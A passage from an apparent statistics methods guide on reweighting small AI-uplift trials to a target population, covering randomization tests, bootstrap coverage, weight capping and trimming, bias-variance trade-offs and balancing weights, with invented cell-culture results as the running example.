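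The ten people in the reweighted pilot can be divided into two arms of five in 252 ways, and 51 of these give an uplift of 70 points or more. The one-sided P value is therefore 0.20. Without weights it is 0.26, so counting one person 16 times adds almost no evidence of an effect. The sandwich standard error would give a P value of about 0.0003.

The weights can stay fixed if they depend only on characteristics recorded before assignment, as the pooled weights in the running example do. Weights computed separately within each arm change with the assignment, so the analyst must recompute them at step 3.

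The test is valid even in tiny samples with extreme weights, but its null hypothesis is narrow: every participant would have had the same outcome in either arm. Rejecting it shows that AI access changed at least one participant's outcome. It doesn't show that the average uplift in the target population differs from zero, because access could help some people and hinder as many others. The test also remains valid if the weights represent the wrong population, so a small P value is no evidence that the reweighting worked.

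### Coverage in simulations

The closest evidence comes from matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC), a method for comparing drugs tested in separate trials. A company usually has individual records from its own trial but only published averages from a competitor's, so it reweights its own patients until their average characteristics match the published ones. An uplift analyst who has only assumed averages for a population of attackers faces the same problem.

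Cheng, Ayyagari and Signorovitch (2019), in *The Statistical Performance of Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons*, simulated trials with 25 to 500 people per arm, a yes-or-no outcome, and 5 or 15 covariates, using 5,000 datasets per setting. Intervals that treated the weights as fixed had close to 95% coverage with 50 or more people per arm. Intervals that accounted for the weights being estimated needed about 150 per arm to reach that coverage with 5 covariates, and still fell slightly short with 15. Coverage dropped for every method at 25 per arm. When the ESS in these smallest trials was no larger than the number of covariates, fixed-weight intervals contained the true value only 68% to 88% of the time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such estimates are suspect, which would include those from an uplift trial with an ESS of 10 and a dozen recorded characteristics.

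*Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020) likewise found that sandwich standard errors understate the uncertainty of MAIC when the ESS is small. The bootstrap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, Remiro-Azócar (2022) simulated trials of 140 and 200 people with three covariates and recomputed the weights in each of 2,000 resamples. In the hardest setting, which had 140 people and averages three-quarters of a standard deviation from the target on every covariate, the 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. The large-sample formula for shifted normal covariates implies an ESS of about 21 per arm in that setting, close to the ESS of the internet arm in the running example. In one of the 5,000 simulated trials, no valid weights existed because every participant was below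 the target average on one covariate. Remiro-Azócar suggests that the normal multiplier of 1.96 may explain the low coverage and that a t-distribution might work better, but leaves the choice of degrees of freedom open.

The largest comparison of methods, in *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (Zhang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), involves weights for treatment rather than for participation in a trial. It used 160 scenarios, each simulated 10,000 times, with 100 to 1,000 people and ten covariates. The sandwich estimator that allowed for estimated weights was the least reliable. When only 10% of people received the treatment, its coverage was often below 85% even with 1,000 people. Treating the weights as fixed, which many analysts consider cautious, also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. The bootstrap with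 recomputed weights had coverage above 95% in small samples and closer to 95% as samples grew, and its percentile intervals did better than those based on a standard error. However, the comparison left out the combinations of small samples and rare treatment in which the weighting model often failed to fit, which are the cases most like a small uplift trial with a rare profile.

Fixed-weight standard errors can also be too large. In simulations of 100 people with three covariates, *On matching-adjusted indirect comparison and calibration estimation* (2021) reports an average standard error of 0.102 for conventional MAIC, although the estimates varied by only 0.068. This can happen when the covariates in the weights strongly predict the outcome, because matching their averages removes much of the random variation that a fixed-weight formula still includes. Bootstrap intervals in the same setting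 had 92.7% coverage.

In simulations with 250 people, *Simulating data from marginal structural models for a survival time outcome* (2023) found that the bootstrap gave very poor standard errors in a few datasets, though its intervals still had better coverage than sandwich intervals. Overall, the evidence favors using a percentile bootstrap with recomputed weights for the interval, provided few resamples fail, and a randomization test to check whether there was any effect.

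### When the estimate is not approximately normal

All of these intervals except those from randomization tests rely on large-sample theory. Under the usual theory, the error of a weighted average approaches a normal distribution as the trial grows, but only if the weighted outcomes have a finite variance. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, work out what happens when the variance is infinite. They use an index γ to describe how common very small participation probabilities are, where the share of people whose probability is below a small value x is roughly proportional to x^(γ − 1). When γ is 2, small probabilities are about as common as under a uniform distribution. When γ is lower, they are more common and the variance is infinite.

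If γ is at least 2, the estimate still has a normal limit. Below 2, its error approaches a Lévy stable distribution, which has heavier tails and is usually asymmetric. An interval symmetric around the estimate then has the wrong shape. The typical error also shrinks more slowly with sample size, roughly in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/γ)). If γ is 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many people instead of four.

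A normally distributed covariate can produce this if the target population is much more spread out than the recruits. If the covariate's variance in the target is k times its variance among the recruits, with k above 1, the weights have an index of k/(k − 1). This is 2 when the target's variance is double, and 1.5 when it is triple. If only the averages differ, the variance of the weights is finite. It is also finite for a covariate with a few categories, provided every category in the target is present among the recruits. The internet arm of the running example would therefore have a normal limit as the trial grew, and its only problem is that seven people are too few for the normal approximation to hold.

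The ordinary bootstrap fails when the variance is infinite, even in large samples. However many people join the trial, the largest weighted outcome still accounts for much of the estimate's error, so the bootstrap distribution depends on how often each resample includes that person. Ma and Wang use subsampling instead. The analyst draws many smaller samples without replacement, divides the error in each by its own standard error, and uses the distribution of these ratios to set the interval. This captures the asymmetry and doesn't require knowing γ. But a small trial has too few people to subsample this way. For example, 18% of random 15-person subsets of the internet arm would contain no degree-holders.

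### Uncertainty about the target population

Resampling participants shows how the result might change with different recruits, but it doesn't account for errors in the target's assumed composition. Cheng and colleagues separate the variance into three parts, which come from the participants' outcomes, the estimated weights and the target's estimated averages. In MAIC, leaving out the third part usually makes the interval slightly too wide, because the competitor's trial supplies both the averages and the outcomes for comparison, and chance errors in the two partly cancel. Uplift trials have no outcomes from the target population to cancel errors in the averages, so leaving out the third part makes the interval too narrow.

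If the analyst has a sample from the target population, they can correct for this by resampling it too, separately from the trial, and recomputing the weights from both. A modeled population of attackers has no such sample, so the analyst can only repeat the calculation with other plausible compositions of that population. The next table shows this for the invented cell-culture results, using the ordinary large-sample margin of error.

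| Assumed share of degree-holders | Transported uplift | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.7 points | ±18 |
| 60% | 11.4 points | ±27 |
| 90% | 10.0 points | ±39 |

The estimate changes little here because the invented uplift is similar in both education groups. If it were 40 points for degree-holders and 10 for everyone else, raising the share of degree-holders from 30% to 90% would move the estimate from 19 to 37 points. Reporting a separate interval for each composition is better than combining them into one. A combined interval would require a probability for each composition, and readers could not tell how much of its width came from the trial and how much from the analyst's judgment about attackers.

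## Trimming and truncating weights

An analyst can stop a few participants from dominating an estimate by truncating or trimming the weights. Truncation caps weights at a maximum and keeps every participant, while trimming drops participants whose weights or participation probabilities are extreme. Either step usually makes the estimate less variable, but the weighted sample then no longer matches the target population.

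Authors use "trimming" and "truncation" inconsistently. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, and Remiro-Azócar use "trimming" for excluding people and "truncation" for capping weights. But Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, follow survey statisticians in calling capping "trimming". *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* also uses "trimming" for setting the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile, whereas *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting* uses it for excluding people. If a study reports only that it "trimmed at the 99th percentile", readers can't tell whether the people with the largest weights are still in the analysis.

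Some analysts cap the fitted probability instead of the weight. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* gives the example of raising every probability below 0.05 to 0.05. That limits an inverse-probability weight to 20 and an inverse-odds weight to 19.

### Capping step by step

The basic procedure is short:

1. Compute the weights in each arm and divide them by the arm's average, so that an ordinary participant has a weight near 1.
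2. Replace every weight above the cap with the cap.
3. Renormalize, so that the weights in each arm sum to one.
4. Compare the weighted covariate averages with the target's, and compare the two arms with each other.
5. Recompute the uplift, its standard error and the effective sample size, and report them beside the uncapped results.

Step 3 can push a weight back above the cap. In the arm of 30, one person has 30% of the weight. Cutting that share to 10% leaves a total of 80%, and renormalizing raises the share to 12.5%. To hold the person at 10%, the analyst has to give the excess to the other 29 participants. The capping function in a widely used survey package works this way, according to R Documentation's *Trim sampling weights*. If the extra weight lifts somebody else above the cap, the analyst caps and redistributes again.

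Step 4 matters most in a small trial, because the same cap can affect the two arms differently. In the running example, a cap of 3 lowers the degree-holders' share of the internet arm from 60% to 42% but leaves the AI arm at 60%, because a degree-holder's weight there is only 2.96. Suppose 95% of degree-holders and 50% of other participants succeed in either arm, so AI access has no effect. The weighted success rates would be 69% in the internet arm and 77% in the AI arm, so capping alone would produce an apparent uplift of 8 percentage points.

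The analyst can avoid this by choosing the same share for degree-holders in both arms and setting each arm's cap to produce it. For a share of 32%, the caps are 1.94 in the internet arm and 0.93 in the AI arm. The effective sample size rises from 18.6 to 46 in the internet arm and from 37 to 68 in the AI arm.

After capping weights, survey statisticians often recalibrate them to known population totals. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke describe this procedure for PIAAC, an international survey of adult literacy, in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*. It works when the large weights come from something other than the calibration variables. In PIAAC, a person chosen from a household with seven eligible adults gets seven times the weight of someone from a household with one. In the running example, education is the only source of unequal weights, so recalibrating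 to 60% degree-holders would restore the original weights exactly.

### Rules for setting the cap

*Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models* (Cole and Hernán, 2008) is closely associated with percentile caps in epidemiology. The analyst lowers weights above a high percentile to that percentile, often raises weights below a low percentile in the same way, and checks how the estimate and its standard error change as the caps tighten. When both caps reach the median, all the weights are equal.

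Lee and colleagues tested capping weights at percentiles from the 99th down to the 50th in simulated observational studies of 500 people with ten covariates. They weighted untreated people by the odds of treatment, which has the same form as weighting trial participants by the odds of belonging to the target. When the logistic model for treatment had the right form, capping hardly reduced bias. When the model omitted ten interactions and three squared terms, the best cap, at the 87th percentile, reduced the bias from 30.3% of the true effect to 6.5%. With fewer omitted terms, the 95th percentile was best. Lowering the cap below the best level substantially increased the bias, although the standard error kept falling.

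The gains came mainly from repairing a bad model. Random forests, a machine-learning method, also produced some very large weights in these simulations, but capping them helped little because the estimates were already fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues conclude that analysts should work on the model before capping weights. In the running example, the weights come from counting degree-holders, so there is no fitted model to repair and capping can only gain precision by adding bias.

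Survey statisticians have developed other rules, several of which Frank Potter described in 1990. One comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American program of school tests, and sets the cap at

√(c × average squared weight),

where c is usually 10. Another uses the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, tried these rules on 1,000 samples of 1,000 census tracts. The first has an awkward feature: a very large weight raises the average squared weight and therefore its own cap. The caps based on the interquartile range barely changed from one sample to the next. Capping reduced the mean squared error for the three variables that had little correlation with the weights, but it could increase the error where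 the correlation was stronger.

A simpler survey rule caps weights at a multiple of the median weight, such as 3.5 times. PIAAC's statisticians also multiplied this cap by the square root of the design effect, to avoid capping too many weights in countries where the weights vary more. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues compared three rules in 11 countries and found that none changed the standard error of the average or median numeracy score by as much as 5% in any country. Each country had at least 5,000 respondents, and the rules affected few of them.

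Neither fixed caps nor percentiles adjust enough for sample size. As a sample grows, variance shrinks but the bias from a fixed cap remains, so the cap should rise. In 2008 the statistician Edward Ionides proposed a cap of √n times the average weight for importance sampling, where n is the sample size. Before renormalization, this limits each participant to 1/√n of the total weight, or 18% in an arm of 30 and 3% in a sample of 1,000.

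The next table applies these rules separately to each arm of the running example. Each entry is the degree-holders' share of the weight after capping and renormalization.

| Cap | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 95th percentile | 60% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 60% |
| Median plus 4 interquartile ranges | 10% | 20% |
| 3.5 times the median | 27% | 47% |
| 3.5 times the median, times √(design effect) | 43% | 56% |
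| √(10 × average squared weight) | 60% | 60% |
| √n times the average weight | 60% | 60% |

Three of these rules have no effect, and one removes the weighting altogether. That rule bases its cap on the interquartile range of the weights, which is zero in both arms because fewer than a quarter of the participants have degrees. The cap therefore equals the weight of a participant without a degree, and everyone ends up with the same weight. The rules with an intermediate effect leave the two arms with different shares of degree-holders. Most of the rules come from surveys and simulations with hundreds or thousands of different weights, so they are poorly suited to an arm with only two.

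### Why percentile caps fail in small arms

In an arm of 40, the top 1% is less than one participant. By one common definition, the 99th percentile of the 40 weights is the largest weight, so capping at that value changes nothing. Software that interpolates puts the percentile between the two largest weights, so capping there lowers only the largest.

The difference matters when one weight is much larger than the rest. Suppose one of the 40 people has 30% of the total weight and the others share the remainder equally. Capping at the 99th percentile leaves that person's share at 30% under the first definition and reduces it to 21% with interpolation. Capping at the 95th percentile, which is roughly the third-largest weight, reduces it to 2.5%, the same as everyone else's. Getting a share between these results would require a choice of percentile too fine to justify.

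The internet arm of the running example has a similar jump. Seven of its 72 participants (9.7%) have the large weight, so a cap at the 95th percentile changes nothing, while one at the 90th removes the weighting completely. Neither cap changes the AI arm, where 20.3% have degrees. An analyst who capped both arms at the 90th percentile would compare an internet arm containing 10% degree-holders with an AI arm containing 60%.

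Percentile caps work better when there are more weights and they vary continuously. Remiro-Azócar also capped weights at the 95th percentile in the simulated trials of 140 and 200 people with continuous covariates, and reports that this worked well, while calling the choice somewhat arbitrary. But a percentile cap doesn't take into account whether the highest weights are large enough to cause trouble. It lowers the top few weights even in an arm where no one has much more weight than anyone else, and it may leave several dominant people untouched if they all have the same weight.

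### What capping gains and costs

With two profiles, the analyst can calculate the cost of a cap directly. Let p be the degree-holders' share of the target population and q their share of the weight after capping, set to be the same in both arms. Let τ₁ be the uplift among degree-holders, τ₀ the uplift among everyone else, and δ the difference τ₁ − τ₀. The target's uplift is pτ₁ + (1 − p)τ₀. The capped estimate has an average of qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀. Subtracting the first from the second gives

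bias = (q − p)δ.

Now let V₁ and V₀ be the variances of the estimated uplift in the two groups. Each adds the variance from the internet arm to the variance from the AI arm. If every outcome has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no result, then

V₁ = 0.25/7 + 0.25/15 = 0.052 and V₀ = 0.25/65 + 0.25/59 = 0.008.

The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent, and

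variance = q²V₁ + (1 − q)²V₀.

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

(q − p)²δ² + q²V₁ + (1 − q)²V₀.

Its slope with respect to q is zero when (q − p)δ² + qV₁ − (1 − q)V₀ = 0. Solving for q gives the share with the smallest error:

q = (pδ² + V₀) / (δ² + V₁ + V₀).

If δ is very large, the best share approaches p, and capping is a mistake. If δ is zero, there is no bias, and the best share is V₀/(V₁ + V₀), or 13%, which is close to the 15% of all trial participants who have degrees.

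The table gives the root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Difference in uplift, δ | Full weighting (q = 60%) | Trial's own mix (q = 15%) | Best share | Error at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14.2 | 8.4 | 13% | 8.4 |
| 20 points | 14.2 | 12.3 | 32% | 11.1 |
| 50 points | 14.2 | 24.0 | 51% | 13.3 |

When the difference δ is 20 points, using the trial's own mix gives an estimate that is on average closer to the target's uplift than full weighting does, despite a bias of 9 points. When δ is 50 points, the bias is 22.5 points, which is much worse than the noise that full weighting adds. The two approaches have equal error when δ is about 25.5 points. The sign of δ doesn't matter, because the formula contains only its square.

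Even the best share reduces the error only modestly, from 14.2 to 11.1 points when δ is 20 points and by less than one point when δ is 50. The best share also depends on δ, which the trial measures very poorly. The observed difference in uplift has a standard error of √(V₁ + V₀), or 25 points, so its 95% margin is ±48 points. An analyst who observed a difference of 20 points could not rule out a true difference of zero, for which the trial's own mix is nearly ideal, or of 60, for which that mix would be badly wrong.

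### Choosing the cap from the outcomes

Some methods nevertheless estimate the best cap from the data. Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, calculate an approximate mean squared error for each possible cap and choose the cap with the lowest. They estimate the variance from the weighted outcomes. To estimate the bias, they fit a model that predicts outcomes from treatment and covariates, then use it to calculate how far each cap would move the estimate. As the sample grows, the variance shrinks and the method chooses higher caps, so it eventually gives the same answer as uncapped weights.

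Their simulations support raising the cap with sample size, but also show that sample size alone isn't enough to determine the cap. In a setting where some treatment probabilities were close to zero, the best fixed cap was 14 with 100 people, 29 with 500 and 50 with 2,500. In a milder setting, it stayed between 10 and 12 at all three sizes. A cap of 10 was adequate in the smallest samples, but in the largest ones its mean squared error in the difficult settings was about six to eight times that of the data-adaptive method.

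The method was less useful with only 100 people. It clearly improved on uncapped weights in the difficult settings, but a fixed cap of 20 did almost exactly as well. It also depended on a reasonable model of the outcome. When that model omitted both of the most important covariates, the adaptive estimate had a larger mean squared error than the uncapped one at every sample size, about 1.2 times as large with 100 people and 20 times as large with 2,500. To avoid this failure, Bembom and van der Laan recommend a more flexible outcome model that uses the fitted treatment probability as its only covariate, though this gives up some precision.

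The running example shows why small trials are difficult for such methods even when nothing is misspecified. If the analyst puts the observed difference in uplift into the formula for the best share, and the two groups' estimated uplifts are normally distributed, the error is 11.5 points when the true difference is zero, 12.7 when it is 20, and 15.0 when it is 50. The method is more accurate than full weighting in the first two cases and less accurate in the third, though at a true difference of 20 points it is slightly less accurate than the trial's own mix.

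Noise in the observed difference causes this. When the true difference is zero, the square of the observed difference still averages V₁ + V₀, the same as the square of a true difference of 25 points, so the formula typically gives degree-holders too much weight. When the true difference is 50 points, the observed difference is sometimes close to zero by chance, and the formula then removes most of the weighting even though it is needed.

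### Which way capping moves the estimate

With two profiles, capping the weights always moves the estimate toward the unweighted uplift among the volunteers. This can understate or overstate the risk, depending on which profile gains more from AI access.

| | Degree-holders gain more | Degree-holders gain less |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift among degree-holders | 30 points | 10 points |
| Uplift among others | 10 points | 30 points |
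| Target population (60% degree-holders) | 22 points | 18 points |
| After capping to 32% | 16.4 points | 23.6 points |
| Trial's own mix (15%) | 13 points | 27 points |

When the target population is modeled attackers who are better educated than the volunteers, capping understates the danger of AI access if education increases uplift and overstates it if education reduces uplift. An analyst who calls capping cautious has to explain why one of these cases is more likely, and the trial by Hong and colleagues provides little evidence on this.

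Minimizing the mean squared error also treats an estimate that is 10 points too low as no worse than one that is 10 points too high, but a safety assessor may consider the low estimate worse. If degree-holders gain 20 points more, the fully weighted estimate falls short of the true uplift by more than 10 points in about 24% of trials. Capping to 32% reduces the typical error, but such shortfalls then occur in about 32% of trials. If degree-holders gain 20 points less, capping lowers the proportion to about 5%. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this difference because it measures the variance of the capped estimate, not its bias.

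With more than two profiles, a moderate cap can even move the estimate away from the volunteers' uplift. Suppose that profiles A, B and C make up 5%, 15% and 80% of the trial, and 40%, 40% and 20% of the target. Their weights are 8, 2.67 and 0.25. People with profile B gain 40 points from AI access, and everyone else gains 10. The target's uplift is 22 points and the volunteers' is 14.5. A cap of 2.67 lowers only A's weight, and renormalization shifts much of the lost weight to B, so the estimate rises to 26.4. Tighter caps eventually bring it down to 14.5. The direction of the bias at a particular cap depends on which profiles lose weight, which gain it, and how their uplifts differ, so an analyst can't infer it just by comparing the trial with the target.

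### A different population

Capping or trimming weights can also be seen as changing the estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis estimates. With degree-holders capped at 32% of each arm, the trial gives an unbiased estimate of uplift in a population with 32% degree-holders. However, that is not the population of interest. With several covariates, the population that the capped weights represent may be hard even to describe.

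The people whose weights are capped are often the most informative. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* tested caps at the 1st and 99th percentiles and at the 5th and 95th in 1,000 simulated datasets. Capping made the survival curves less variable but biased them, because it reduced the influence of people with rare combinations of treatment and covariates. In the running example, those people are the seven degree-holders in the internet arm.

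Trimming at least leaves a population that is easier to describe. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out in *Moving the Goalposts* which people to drop from an observational study to estimate an average effect as precisely as possible. Dropping people shrinks the sample, which raises the variance, but it also removes those whose effects are hardest to estimate. Under some conditions, the best rule keeps everyone whose probability of treatment lies between a cutoff and one minus that cutoff. A cutoff of 0.1 is close to the best one for a wide range of distributions. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), made the 0.1 cutoff a popular rule of thumb.

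In a well-known set of data on a job-training program, Crump and colleagues' method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people. The variance fell by a factor of about 160,000, because most of the comparison group were so unlike the trainees that the average effect for everyone was practically impossible to estimate. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the question. They argue that a precise answer about some people can be worth having alongside an imprecise answer about everyone, especially when the aim is to learn whether a treatment harms or benefits at least some group. An uplift trial can have a similar aim. Clear evidence that AI access helps people without degrees would matter even if the trial could not determine how much it helps people with degrees.

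The cutoff of 0.1 doesn't transfer to participation weights. Crump and colleagues derived it for the probability of receiving a treatment. Unlike that probability, the fitted probability of being in the trial depends on how many people the analyst adds to the data. With the 1,000 imaginary target members added to the internet arm earlier, a degree-holder's probability is 1.2%, and the rule drops all seven degree-holders. With 100 imaginary members, it is 7/67, or 10.4%, and the rule keeps them all. The normalized weights are the same in both cases, so whether the degree-holders stay in the analysis would depend on an arbitrary choice of how many imaginary members to add.

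If the analyst drops the degree-holders, the result describes only people without degrees. Its standard error is √V₀, or 9 points, compared with 14 for full weighting. If someone uses this result for the whole target, q is effectively zero and the bias is −0.6δ. The root-mean-square error is 15 points when degree-holders gain 20 points more than others, and 31 when they gain 50 points more. Both errors are larger than with full weighting.

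Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, offer a way to trim while still drawing conclusions about the whole target population. They divide that population into people the trial could not have included, people it represents poorly and people it represents well. The analyst uses weights only for the well-represented group, considers a range of possible effects for the other two, and then combines all three according to their shares of the target population.

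In the invented cell-culture results from the earlier sections, AI access raises success by 14.1 points among people without degrees, who make up 40% of the target. If uplift among degree-holders could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 40 points, uplift in the whole target could range from 5.6 to 29.6 points, before allowing for sampling error. The range depends heavily on judgment, but readers can see that judgment and replace it with their own. Lu and Basu also use judgment when they set the cutoff between good and poor representation by deciding what proportion of the target to keep. Researchers could calculate a range this way whatever their reason for excluding the degree-holders.

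### Fixing the cap in advance

Because the choice of threshold depends so heavily on judgment, an analyst can use it to steer the result. Matsouaka and Zhou warn that arbitrary thresholds allow cherry-picking, and Lee and colleagues warn that capping can be used to reach a desired answer. Even an honest analyst can do this by trying several caps and preferring the one that gives the most believable estimate.

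In the running example, a headline about the direction of AI's effect on the primary outcome could depend on the cap. Suppose that none of the five people who completed the core sequence in the internet arm has a degree, and that one of the four in the AI arm does. With full weighting, AI access raises the target's completion rate by 3.0 points, but at the trial's own mix it lowers the rate by 1.2 points. The estimate is positive if the cap leaves degree-holders with more than 28% of the weight, and negative if the cap is tighter. All of these estimates are well within the margin of error.

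Choosing a cap after seeing the results also biases the estimate. If AI access had no effect on cell culture for anyone, both the fully weighted estimate and the estimate at the trial's own mix would average zero. But an analyst who always reported the higher of the two would find an average uplift of 4.4 points. With two profiles, trying intermediate caps too wouldn't increase this figure, because the estimate is linear in q and its highest value is always at one end of the range.

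*Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis* began with some weights above a million. The researchers tried caps from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile and singled out the lowest estimate, an odds ratio of 6.03, as the most conservative. That choice may be sensible when claiming that a drug is associated with a disease, since a low estimate works against the claim, but in an uplift trial the lowest estimate is the one most likely to miss a danger. In a study of exercise and mortality among older Californians, Bembom and van der Laan found that their data-adaptive cap made a non-significant result statistically significant, although the estimated gain in efficiency was only 7%. An automatic rule set the cap, so nobody chose it for its result, but the change shows that a little capping can be enough to cross a conventional significance threshold.

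The simplest protection is to choose the cap without using outcomes, as Crump and colleagues do with their cutoff. The analyst can do this before the trial starts, or at the latest after seeing the covariates and arm assignments but before seeing who succeeded. The analysis plan should state whether the cap applies to probabilities, raw weights or normalized weights, its value or formula, and how the analyst will redistribute the excess weight and keep the arms comparable. If the plan uses a percentile, it should also define that percentile.

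The two-profile formula suggests a way to pick the value. For any fixed share q, the error grows with the size of δ, so the worst case is the largest difference in uplift that the analyst considers plausible. Entering that difference in the formula gives the q with the smallest worst-case error. An analyst who is confident that degree-holders and others differ by at most 20 points would set q at 32%, and one who thinks 50 points is possible would set it at 51%. Calculating V₁ and V₀ takes only the number of people in each group and an assumed outcome variance, so this method uses no results from the trial. Somebody does have to justify the limit on δ, ideally using other studies or experts who haven't seen the data.

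The analyst should still publish the uncapped estimate beside the capped one, along with a graph of the estimate and its margin of error across the full range of caps. If the line is nearly flat, the choice of cap matters little for that outcome, although a flat line from seven degree-holders may be due to luck. If the line is steep, the participants whose weights the cap lowers have different uplifts from those whose weights it raises, at least in this sample. The capped estimate is then least trustworthy as a description of the target population, even though its interval is narrower.

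## Weights and models that limit extreme weights

Capping and trimming act on weights that are already extreme. An analyst can also keep weights moderate from the start by matching fewer covariates, solving directly for the least variable weights that match the target, changing the population that the estimate describes, or modeling the outcome. None of these methods adds evidence about people who are rare in the trial, so any gain in precision comes from an assumption or from estimating a different quantity.

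### Matching fewer covariates

Weights need to match only the covariates that both modify uplift and differ between the trial and the target. Colnet and colleagues' results show why weighting on others can make the estimate less precise. In the earlier example with three covariates, each half a standard deviation from the target, weighting on all three cut the AI arm's effective sample size to about 36. Weighting on only one would leave it at about 60.

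If the weights omit a covariate that changes uplift, the bias is s × d percentage points, where s is the change in uplift per standard deviation of the covariate and d is how many standard deviations the target is from the volunteers' average. The unweighted cell-culture comparison has a standard error of about 7.8 points. Weighting on one covariate with a half-standard-deviation shift raises it to about 8.8. Omitting the covariate therefore gives a smaller mean squared error if the bias is below about 4 points. With this shift, that means uplift changes by less than about 8 points per standard deviation.

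Hong and colleagues looked for such modification in the cell-culture results, because the later tasks had too few successes. For each covariate, they compared two logistic models, one that let the effect of AI access vary with the covariate and one that did not. They report the variation as a ratio of odds ratios, which is the factor by which the odds ratio for AI access changes for each standard-deviation increase in the covariate. A ratio of 1 means no modification on the odds scale.

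| Covariate | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with LLMs | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

None of these results is significant, but the intervals are wide. Suppose the internet arm's success rate were 55% at every level of biology experience, and uplift were 14 points for a volunteer with average experience. A ratio of 0.68 would then imply an uplift of about 5 points for someone one standard deviation more experienced. At the ends of the interval, that person's uplift would be −12 or 20 points. The data are compatible with anything from a 26-point fall to a 6-point rise in uplift per standard deviation, so the analyst can't tell whether the change is smaller than 8 points.

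The test would have had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true ratio were about 0.37 or 2.7. With a ratio of 0.37, uplift would be about 30 points for someone one standard deviation below the average and −10 points for someone one standard deviation above it. The trial could easily have missed any smaller difference.

Uplift in percentage points can also vary with a trait even when the odds ratio does not, and that variation matters here. Nonverbal reasoning strongly predicted success, with each standard deviation multiplying the odds by 1.91. If AI access multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, the ratio of odds ratios would be 1, but uplift would still be about 14 percentage points for people of average reasoning ability and only 7 for people two standard deviations above average, because most people in the higher group succeed without AI.

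Two of the covariates would be unsuitable for weighting in any case. The researchers gave the reasoning test to 127 people at the end of the study, and YouTube searches happened after assignment. The tests also cover a narrow range of people. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% of volunteers scored 10 or less, so the trial provides little evidence about how uplift changes at a score of 20. The researchers report no test of education, the covariate in the running example.

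If an analyst kept only covariates with significant interactions, none would remain, and the "transported" estimate would equal the unweighted one. The analyst therefore has to choose covariates on substantive grounds and should state how much bias the omitted ones could plausibly cause.

### Balancing weights

Weights from a fitted participation model may fail to match the target's averages. Balancing weights impose the match directly. For each arm, the analyst solves

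minimize Σ ψ(wᵢ)

subject to |Σ wᵢBₖ(Xᵢ) − Bₖ*| ≤ δₖ for every k, and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Each Bₖ is a function of the covariates that the analyst wants to match, such as age, age squared or an indicator for having a degree. Bₖ* is its average in the target population, and δₖ is the largest difference from Bₖ* that the analyst will tolerate. ψ penalizes variation in the weights. Analysts usually also require nonnegative weights.

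With ψ(w) = w², the solution minimizes the sum of squared weights and therefore maximizes the Kish effective sample size (ESS). The statistician José Zubizarreta introduced this version, with tolerances, in 2015 as stable balancing weights. The resulting ESS is an upper limit, so if it is 9, no other nonnegative weights that meet the same constraints will have a higher ESS.

Entropy balancing, which Jens Hainmueller proposed in 2012, uses ψ(w) = w ln w and usually sets every tolerance to zero. Each weight is then proportional to exp(λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂ + ...), where the λ values are those that produce the match. The weights are always positive and have the same form as those used in matching-adjusted indirect comparison.

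Both methods need only the target's averages, not a sample of people from it, so they suit a target that is an assumed population of attackers. Matching averages removes the bias if the expected outcome in each arm is a linear combination of the functions Bₖ. If it isn't, some bias may remain.

The normally distributed covariate from the earlier sections shows how much the choice of ψ matters. If the two distributions differ only in their average, by d standard deviations, entropy balancing in a large trial reproduces their true ratio. The least variable nonnegative weights match the same average with a larger effective sample size.

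| Shift d | Usable fraction, entropy balancing | Usable fraction, least variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 21% |

The extra precision comes from matching less of the distribution. With a shift of 1, for example, the least variable weights match the volunteers' average age to the target's, but the volunteers' weighted standard deviation is only 72% of the target's. People more than two standard deviations above the volunteers' average make up 16% of the target but get 9% of the weight. This is harmless if success changes linearly with age, but not if success rises or falls sharply among the oldest people.

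### How much one-step weights improved a simulation

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call their version one-step weighting because it replaces separate models of participation and treatment with a single optimization in each arm. They tested it in a simulation adapted from Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007). Four hidden, normally distributed covariates determine the outcomes and who enters the study. The analyst usually sees only distorted versions of them, such as exp(U₁/2) instead of U₁.

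In each of 800 runs, about half of a cohort of 1,000 people entered the study. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated the average effect in the whole cohort, which was always zero, by weighting on the first observed covariate, on all four observed covariates or on the four hidden ones. They did this for randomized studies and for observational ones, where the covariates also influenced who received the treatment.

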